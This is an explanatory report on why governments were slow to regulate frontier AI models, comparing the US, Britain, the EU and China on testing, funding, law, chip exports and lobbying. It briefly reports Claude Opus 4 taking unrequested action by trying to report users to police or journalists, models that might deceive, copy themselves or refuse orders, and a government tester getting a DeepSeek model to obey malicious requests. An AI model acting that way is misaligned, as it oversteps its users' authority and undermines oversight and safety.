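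The EU did delay the act's duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring. Companies were due to meet them from August 2026, but the technical standards they needed were not ready, and many companies lobbied for more time. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did not delay the rules for frontier models, which negotiators added in 2023, so the high-risk duties that the Commission designed in 2021 will come into force after them.

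The same amendments banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban has applied since December 2, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that violators can be fined up to 7% of worldwide revenue. Lawmakers moved quickly here because the harm was visible and had identifiable victims. Earlier in the year, X users had been making such images with the company's Grok chatbot.

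### China's review before release

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had the easiest start because it already licensed websites, policed what people posted and had a legal category for online services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In March 2022 it began making such services register the algorithms that choose what users see. Five days before ChatGPT's launch, it issued rules on labeling images, sound and text that software had made or altered.

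China's regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15. A company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment. In practice, the company tests its own model and sends the results to provincial officials, who try the model themselves before the national regulator decides. Companies treat registration as a license. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot to the press in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until August 31. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

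Officials wrote the rules mainly to control what chatbots say. Providers have to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that calls for overthrowing the state, harms the country's image or promotes separatism, along with terrorism, pornography and discrimination. A technical document of February 2024 lists 31 risks for companies to test. It tells them to:

- prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the answers are acceptable
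- prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and have it refuse at least 95% of them
- prepare at least 500 harmless questions, on subjects such as Chinese history and politics, and have it refuse no more than 5%

The last requirement stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive. The document also advises companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but contains no tests for these.

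The rules also do not cover models that companies use only for research or inside their own businesses. This exemption makes sense if the danger is that millions of people read something subversive, but less sense for a danger such as loss of control, which can arise before the public has used the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, foreigners can run it without the filters in the registered Chinese service. CAISI got a DeepSeek model to comply with malicious requests, which suggests that the Chinese review had not made developers build strong safeguards against crime, though CAISI had orders to look for faults in foreign models.

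China was faster, but mainly at regulating content. It had a regulator with staff, legal authority and long experience, and its leaders had seen political speech as a threat for decades. The American chip controls of 2022 came quickly for similar reasons. China moved more slowly on the dangers that worry American and British security officials. A safety framework from a government-backed committee describes the risks of weapons and loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it. The State Council included a general AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans but not its 2025 plan.

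The Chinese case weakens one argument against review before release, that it would stop a country's developers from competing. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies came close to matching the best American models while the rules were in force. This is only weak evidence about safety tests, because a company can filter political answers without making its model less capable at programming or science.

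### The four governments compared

China began requiring review before release, mainly of content, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. The United States began requiring reports from developers after 14 months, then dropped the requirement. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect 32 months after the launch and became enforceable after 44. Britain had no comparable duty after four years, although it was the first of the four to set up a government team to test frontier models.

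Congress was still debating the legal status of CAISI, the US testing body. On June 25, 2026, a House committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The table shows when each kind of action began or took effect.

| Action | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study and government testing | AI Safety Institute announced November 2023; renamed CAISI June 2025 | Taskforce April 2023; UK AISI November 2023 | AI Office 2024 | Network of research institutes February 2025 |
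| Voluntary agreements | Company commitments July 2023; testing agreements August 2024 | Promises of access June 2023; Bletchley November 2023 | Code of practice July 2025 | Company safety commitments December 2024 |
| Required reporting | January 2024 to January 2025 only | None; under consideration October 2026 | August 2025; enforceable August 2026 | Registration of algorithms March 2022; of generative AI August 2023 |
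| Required testing before release | None; House bill November 2026 | None; frontier AI bill promised July 2024 | Developers test their own models, August 2025; enforceable August 2026 | August 2023, mainly for content |
| Power to block or stop a model | No specific law; export controls used June 2026 | None specific to AI models | August 2026; not used by early December | August 2023, for services offered to the public |

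## Why governments were slow: knowledge, staff and legal authority

Governments were slow to regulate frontier models, plausibly because they knew less about the models than the companies did, employed few specialists, and often had no law that clearly allowed them to act. But these problems explain the delay only if they usually stopped governments from acting, and governments acted despite them several times.

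### What developers know and officials don't

Developers watch a model during training, test it for weeks or months and can study how customers use it. Officials usually see the finished product and a report that the company wrote. They may therefore not know which abilities to test for or whether a company's safeguards work, which makes it hard to write rules.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group that wants a larger budget for CAISI, points out that competition makes companies keep much of what they know secret. What they publish circulates mainly among specialists, and briefings for policymakers are rare and tend to be vague.

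Companies may also share less as their models become more dangerous. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, gives the example of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed that the model, when told to take initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. Critics attacked the company, although later tests found similar behavior in other developers' models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose the company to lawsuits or regulation.

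Governments also know things that companies don't. A company can't easily judge whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because it isn't allowed to know most of them. Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024.

Officials did not always use the information they had, which is the best evidence against this explanation. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government's order took it offline in June 2026, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. That same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. IFP says officials had more than a year of warning that models would soon be able to carry out large cyberattacks. Yet the White House had to put together a task force in a hurry when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Weeks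 later, CISA, which helps defend the country's power grids and other critical infrastructure, had no access to the model.

### Acting before the evidence is in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change at first, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

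It fits language models fairly well. In early 2019 few people outside OpenAI could have objected to a rule on models like GPT-2, but nobody knew what the rule should say. By 2026 the military depended on Claude so much that Hegseth allowed up to six months to stop using it.

The dilemma is much stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but nobody can recall open weights after release. Yet in July 2024 a Commerce Department agency under Biden recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them, and Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release more. If worry about losing control had guided policy, governments would have acted most urgently on these models.

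Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily reverse and whose mistakes they would quickly discover, rather than to wait. A duty to report test results meets both conditions.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma" between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long for proof. It would exist even if models stayed easy to change, because serious harm could come before the proof.

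Egan and colleagues add that many defenses take a long time to build. Preparing for biological attacks made easier by AI requires better disease surveillance and stocks of medicine, and preparing for more cyberattacks requires stronger power grids and hospitals. A government that waits until the danger is certain loses time to build them. They also accept that early alarms can be wrong. In March 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and Egan and colleagues think the United States would have missed important breakthroughs if training had stopped then. This is a good argument against a halt, but a reporting duty would not have stopped the work.

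Experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022, specialists and experienced forecasters gave an AI system between a 2.3% and an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the 2025 International Math Olympiad, a contest for high school students. A Google system did so in July 2025. In a separate survey, most of the expert virologists expected that no AI model would outperform a top team of virologists on difficult laboratory questions until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025.

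Egan and colleagues chose these two forecasts because they were so wrong, so the examples do not show how often experts underestimate AI. Both forecasts also concern test scores, which are limited evidence of danger. A gold medal in mathematics is not itself a threat, and answering questions about virology is easier than growing a virus. Still, the forecasts make it easier to forgive officials who were surprised in 2023. By late 2025, after several such surprises, a plan that depended on slow progress was harder to defend.

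Governments often wait for a disaster before they act, so their slowness on AI was ordinary. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how Congress could restrict dangerous models, notes that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Congress passed its main banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis had pushed unemployment to 10%.

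### CAISI's budget and staff

Testing a frontier model requires people who could earn far more by building one. It also requires computing power and, to test for weapons-related risks, access to classified information. An agency without these has to rely on the developer's own tests.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. House members who wanted more money for CAISI's parent agency, NIST, wrote in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that NIST as a whole had received $1.85 billion. CAISI's $10 million is about half of one percent of that.

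| Budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026, including the loan | About $15 million |
| CAISI under the House bill that would put it into law | $20 million |
| The administration's request for CAISI in fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| What CAISI needs, according to Egan and colleagues | $59 million |
| What CAISI needs, according to IFP | $84 million |
| UK AISI in fiscal 2026 | $88 million |
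| What CAISI needs, according to Representative Jay Obernolte, the House bill's Republican sponsor | About $100 million |

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Transformer reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The difference may be due partly to staffing and partly to what each institute could publish or chose to examine.

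Low pay makes it hard for the U.S. government to hire AI staff. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the 2025 salary limit for most federal employees at $195,200. A few senior officials can earn up to $250,600, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The institute usually supports the administration, but it calls the government "structurally unable" to meet its needs in AI.

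These figures explain why CAISI is small, but they don't show that it had to be. IFP's $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. British civil servants also earn much less than AI engineers, yet UK AISI hired many people from AI companies. CAISI has also attracted some well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

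The administration also made the shortage worse. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a government that distrusts former employees of one of them loses a large share of the qualified candidates. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

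CAISI still had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

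Other agencies had similar trouble. In April 2026 CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, and the administration wanted to cut its budget by another $707 million, MeriTalk reported. The White House science office, which coordinates technology policy, received $8 million in both 2025 and 2026, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and the administration requested the same amount for 2027.

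### Expertise in Congress

Few members of Congress have technical training. According to ClearanceJobs, Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told a conference that only 10 members had engineering backgrounds. Members therefore depend on staff, agencies and lobbyists to explain how a model works and whether a proposed test would find anything.

Congress used to have its own specialists in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study new technologies for its committees. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the office. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it as part of its spending cuts. The office had about 140 permanent employees and cost about $22 million a year, more than CAISI receives now. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has done some of the same work since, and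 set up a larger science and technology team in 2019.

The old office might have helped members tell a serious warning from a sales pitch. But its studies often took more than a year, and members complained that some arrived after the votes they were meant to inform. At that pace, a study of GPT-4 would have come out after several other models had overtaken it.

Members of Congress had concerns as varied in 2026 as at the Senate hearing of 2023. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April House meeting where they raised federal workers' use of chatbots, fake pornographic images, energy use and models that might refuse military orders. One asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said, "I don't have faith in this institution".

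Members of Congress knew little about AI, but they still legislated on it when they agreed on the harm. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Members could see who was hurt without understanding how an image generator works. Congress also regulates medicines and aircraft without being expert in either, because it sets goals and leaves the details to an agency's specialists, but it never gave an agency that job for frontier models.

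### Too many committees

Congress does most of its detailed work on bills in committees, each responsible for certain subjects, and AI falls under many committees. The House speaker can send a bill that affects several subjects to several committees, and any chair who dislikes it can delay it.

The House Science Committee oversees almost all federal research, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, and therefore oversees CAISI. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts* cites the committee's responsibility for energy, telecommunications, health care and the environment as the reason for its interest in AI and data centers. The armed services, intelligence, judiciary and foreign affairs committees also have claims to jurisdiction. In the Senate, the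 Banking Committee oversees export controls.

Committees argue over these boundaries even when they are investigating the same thing. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who objected on November 30 that the committee had been left out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive about chips reaching China.

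One remedy would be a single committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become speaker in January 2027, had not ruled one out in October. But in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own responsibilities, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both houses, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of the idea. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee or agreed on what a final AI bill should contain.

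In 1946 Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which controlled nearly all nuclear legislation for three decades. It worked quickly and its members became experts, but critics thought it did more to promote the nuclear industry than to supervise it. Congress abolished it in 1977. A similar committee for AI could develop the same problem, especially if its members rely on a few companies for information.

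Divided responsibility can slow a bill on which members disagree, but it matters much less when party leaders want the bill. In March 2024 members introduced a bill to ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Two days later the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0, and President Biden signed a version of it 50 days after it was introduced.

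### What the law allows

The executive branch can act without Congress only if an existing statute lets it. Biden based his reporting rule on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress wrote to supply the military. The act lets the president collect information from companies, make them fill defense orders first, and pay them to expand production. It doesn't clearly let officials forbid the release of a dangerous model. Hegseth's threat to use the act to obtain Claude without restrictions also raised the question of whether the government can force a company to make a product it doesn't sell. No court has had to decide that question for a language model.

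A licensing law would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent is the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption export rules in the 1990s. Judges accepted that source code, which programmers write and read, can express ideas, but they did not extend this to object code, which only a machine can use. Mark and Scher think courts would probably treat a model's algorithms like source code and leave its weights unprotected. But they expect the First Amendment to protect text that people write with models, so a developer could argue that banning a model restricts its users' speech.

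Mark and Scher think Congress could require approval before release if it included proper safeguards. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a state board could review films before their release only if the board decided quickly, had the burden of justifying any ban and allowed a prompt appeal to a judge. The American AI Security Act has one similar safeguard, which would let developers deploy a model if the government missed its deadline. Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because it would stop people from publishing ideas. They say the government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

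In June 2024 the Supreme Court made it riskier for agencies to stretch old statutes to cover new problems. Since 1984 courts had generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear law if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. An agency that claims power over AI under an old statute can now lose in court even if its reading is reasonable. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but it has to say so in the law, and writing such a law takes technical expertise that Congress lacks.

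Under the separate "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized any agency decision of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system would need a new law. They also warn that normal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and considers comments, may be too slow for AI. For example, the Commerce Department's permanent reporting rule was still unfinished four months after the department published a draft.

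Legal limits are a convincing explanation for the lack of licensing, but a less convincing one for the lack of milder rules. *Loper Bright* was decided 19 months after ChatGPT's launch, so it cannot explain what agencies failed to do before then. No court blocked Biden's reporting rule in the year it lasted. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most ordinary court challenges, so officials could stop Anthropic's models more freely than they could have required a test of them.

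Courts may also uphold restrictions on speech when the government cites national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law, even though about 170 million Americans used the app.

### Quick action under the same limits

Legal limits explain Britain's slowness least well. Britain has no First Amendment, and its Parliament can pass almost any law a majority wants. UK AISI also has much better staff and funding than CAISI. If a lack of legal authority, staff or funding were the main obstacle, Britain should have been the first democracy to require tests of frontier models, but it still has no bill to do so.

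American officials moved fast with little preparation. In 2022 they restricted chip sales to China using powers they already had. In June 2026 they stopped two models, when their own testing center had a budget of about $15 million and little say in the decision. Members of Congress who passed the TikTok law had no more engineering training than those who failed to pass an AI testing law.

In each of these fast cases, officials were forbidding something, which takes less knowledge than supervising it. An export ban can work even if the officials who order it can't explain how a chip or a model works, although they may ban the wrong thing. Mandatory testing needs specialists, reliable tests and a decision about what counts as failing. Limited knowledge and staffing therefore explain the lack of American testing rules fairly well, and help explain why officials used such blunt tools instead.

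Limits on knowledge, staff and legal authority do not explain why Congress never passed a reporting law. The Commerce Department had already written the questions and required companies to answer them in 2024. In 2025, California and New York both passed laws requiring the largest developers to report serious safety incidents, although they were bound by the same First Amendment and had no classified intelligence or national laboratories to advise them.

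## Why governments were slow: China, money and disagreement about the risk

Officials could have done more with the knowledge, staff and laws they had, so the delay must also have reflected what they wanted to do. American politicians usually cited competition with China as their reason for leaving developers alone.

### The argument that rules would help China

When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to adopt European-style rules. Companies had told the White House much the same thing in March. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. OpenAI warned that state laws could undermine national security, and offered a voluntary partnership with the government. Anthropic also wanted to keep America's lead, but it asked for federal agencies that could quickly test any powerful model.

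Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collected these statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). He thinks the argument needs three premises, all of which have to be true:

- a country that develops AI faster for a while can turn this into a lasting lead
- safety rules slow developers down enough to matter in the race
- getting there first adds more to a country's security than the hurried release of lightly tested models takes away

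Abiri rejects all three. He disputes the first with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Costs fell quickly, companies published their models, and researchers took what they knew to new employers.

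These scores may exaggerate how close China was. People's preferences between chat answers reveal little about a model's hacking ability, and the gap on any test shrinks as both sides approach full marks. But other estimates also suggest a short lead. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, said in a June 2026 interview that China was about eight months behind. The council republished the interview as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*.

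The best reply to Abiri is that the next lead may differ from earlier ones. If a model becomes good enough to build its own successor, the first developer to have one might improve so fast that nobody could catch up. Mallaby calls this the "singularity delusion". He argues that companies and armies will still need time to work out how to use a new model and who is liable when it fails, as well as data centers and electricity to run it. These obstacles would slow a model's spread through the economy, but they might not stop a laboratory from using it for its own research. Past data can't settle whether a runaway lead will happen, and anyone who expects one has a reason to worry about losing even a few months.

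The second premise is that rules would delay developers by that many months. Abiri's evidence against it is only suggestive, because it comes largely from environmental regulation, where researchers have generally found small effects on competitiveness. The actual proposals are better evidence. The American AI Security Act would let the government review a model for up to 60 days. That is a quarter of an eight-month lead, but a developer would lose all of that time only if it stopped work during the review, and it could keep training its next model. A duty to report test results would cause much less delay.

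China reviews chatbots before release too, but Abiri notes that its regulators loosened their rules with competition in mind. They dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy between the draft and final versions of their 2023 measures.

On the third premise, Abiri warns of propaganda and cyberattacks in the near term, biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. If leads last only months, a country that hurries gets only a brief advantage before its rivals have the same dangerous abilities. This is a good argument against having no rules, but it does not show that a country would be safe if it slowed down alone, because American rules cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model. The China argument is therefore a fairly strong reason to avoid a long unilateral halt, but a weak reason to reject a reporting duty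 or a short review.

### Selling the H200 to China

Chip sales are a good test of how much the lead over China mattered to officials, because the government could directly control them. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government would collect a 25% duty on it.

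Officials had a security argument for the sale. They had concluded that bans were pushing Huawei and other Chinese companies to improve their own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Selling an older American chip might slow that progress while Nvidia's newest designs stayed off limits. The administration said the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), but Tom's Hardware put the H200 only one generation behind and considered it fully capable of training modern large models.

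In January 2026 the Commerce Department began deciding case by case whether to allow sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. A Chinese buyer had to have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent tester in the United States had to check the product. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely. About a week later his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill requiring licenses for certain chips, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026).

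On November 19, 2026, Mast published the licensing records. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and a similar chip from AMD. The Standard's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, which together account for about 31% of the approved chips, were all on the Pentagon's list of companies it says support China's military.

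A single order could have made a large difference to a Chinese developer. An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If Alibaba's 75,000 chips ran at 40% of that speed, they would do

75,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^19 operations a second,

and would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting rule, in about 39 days.

Few of the chips seem to have arrived. None had shipped by May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. China's regulators may have been partly responsible, since they had considered limiting imports to protect Chinese chipmakers.

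The records suggest that commercial interests influenced the decision, within limits set by security. Nvidia's best chips remained banned, and the Commerce Department approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies wanted to sell. But a 25% duty does nothing for security, and a government worried mainly about China's army would have had trouble approving so many chips for companies on its own military list. The sale is also hard to reconcile with the claim that America's lead was too fragile for safety rules, because nearly 900,000 chips would have helped Chinese developers more directly than a reporting requirement would have hindered American ones.

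### The Nvidia controversy

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and faced allegations of helping to supply restricted ones to China.

The central allegation remains unproven. The attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not decided whether she was a spy, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony on December 3 that he had not given her confidential information, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang, 2026).

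The more important question for policy is how the government treated Nvidia. The Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Nvidia may have had the agents' investigation stopped, but officials also send prosecutors cases they consider serious. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but so far this is only a suspicion.

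The government's speed after the story broke is better evidence. On November 16, Commerce restricted Chinese developers' ability to rent banned chips through data centers abroad, a loophole members of Congress had been trying to close since at least 2024. A week later it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and it had the legal power to take both steps earlier.

At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Huang increase Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, was almost as critical. Huang had spent much of the previous year lobbying the president about China. He told the senators he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough "until recently", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen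 Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

### What companies and investors spent

AI companies report their federal lobbying every quarter. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to about $3 million over the same period. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, reported more than $24 million in 2024. The filings list the bills and issues a company discussed, but not how much it spent on each.

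Campaign money arrived later and in larger amounts. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group opposes what it considers excessive regulation, especially by states, and began with more than $100 million in pledges. Its filings for 2025 show about $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and about the same from Brockman and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had put $65 million into its own groups, mainly for state elections.

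Supporters of regulation also had money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards and is led by two former congressmen, one Republican and one Democratic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had been funding AI safety research and advocacy for years. In 2023, Politico reported that it was also paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. Opponents of regulation, who were accused of buying influence, thought its supporters were doing the same.

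It is much harder to show that any of this money changed a law. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent less than $600,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, and Leading the Future did not exist until 2025, so neither explains why Congress did so little after its first hearings. The industry's largest legislative effort of 2025, the moratorium on state AI laws, lost 99 to 1. Trump's order that December gave Google and OpenAI some of what they had requested in March, but his administration already disliked regulation and may have needed no persuading. David Sacks, the venture investor then advising the White House on AI, also favored preempting state laws.

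New York's RAISE Act is a similar case. The legislature passed it in June 2025. In November Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a sponsor of the act, and in December Governor Hochul insisted on weakening it. The threat may have influenced her, but she also had a policy reason to match California's law, and companies had been asking her for changes since the summer.

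Huang's lobbying has the closest documented connection to a decision, because he repeatedly met the president and then got approval for the sale he wanted, but officials also had their own argument for selling. From 2025 on, the money made supporting regulation politically riskier, since any legislator could see that a well-funded group might campaign against them. That risk plausibly influenced bills that never reached a vote, but its effect is almost impossible to measure because there are no votes to examine.

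### Experts disagreed about which danger mattered

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought the idea was absurd. He compared it to demanding safe jet airliners in 1925, before anyone knew how to build them.

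Another group thought the focus on catastrophe was a distraction. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, argued that companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and filling the internet with synthetic text. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products did.

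Most AI researchers were somewhere in between. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, the median respondent gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Such estimates are little more than informed guesses, and they changed with the wording of the question. An official could fairly cite the same result to show that most researchers expected no disaster or that they thought one alarmingly likely.

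In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave officials a more developed reason for patience. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. They would therefore rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents than restrict who can have powerful models, which they think would concentrate power in a few companies. Their argument is more convincing about jobs than about cyberattacks, since a criminal group can adopt a new tool much faster than a hospital can.

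Gebru and Bender disagreed with Hinton about the danger. Both sides wanted rules, but their disagreement made it harder to pass any. Bills dealt either with weapons or with discrimination and copyright, and members of Congress who wanted neither kind could say that the experts disagreed.

Experts also disagreed about open-weight models. Supporters valued them because outsiders can study them, small companies can build on them cheaply, and users do not have to send private data to a large American company. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should measure "marginal risk", the danger these models add beyond what people can already do with search engines and other tools. They found that most studies of the dangers had not measured it.

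On the other side, Mallaby cites a cyberattack in Mexico in which hackers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies cut the hackers off, which they could not have done with open weights. He expects a Chinese company to publish a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before long, and would relax some chip controls in return for a joint agreement to prevent this.

Mallaby blames commercial interests for the lack of restrictions on open-weight models, since Meta builds them and nobody wants to stop. Huang, whose company sells chips used to run such models, testified that they were important for American innovation and safety research. Users who could not get American open-weight models could also switch to Chinese ones. This risk, together with disagreement among serious researchers, gave officials an unusually good excuse not to restrict the models.

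### A survey of national security professionals

Security experts were worried, judging by a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, published in September 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The researchers invited 350 people through their own professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. They collected answers from April 30 to July 15, 2026, mostly online, and offered each person $150.

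Most respondents (72%) listed deliberate misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons, among their top three AI threats to the country. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Respondents named slow response (59%) and legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) as the biggest gaps in the country's defenses.

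The researchers' most striking result, and their weakest, is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. Only 56 of the 111 gave usable answers to both questions, so the figure represents about 34 people. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), leaves this out. It also says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control, which misreads the median estimate.

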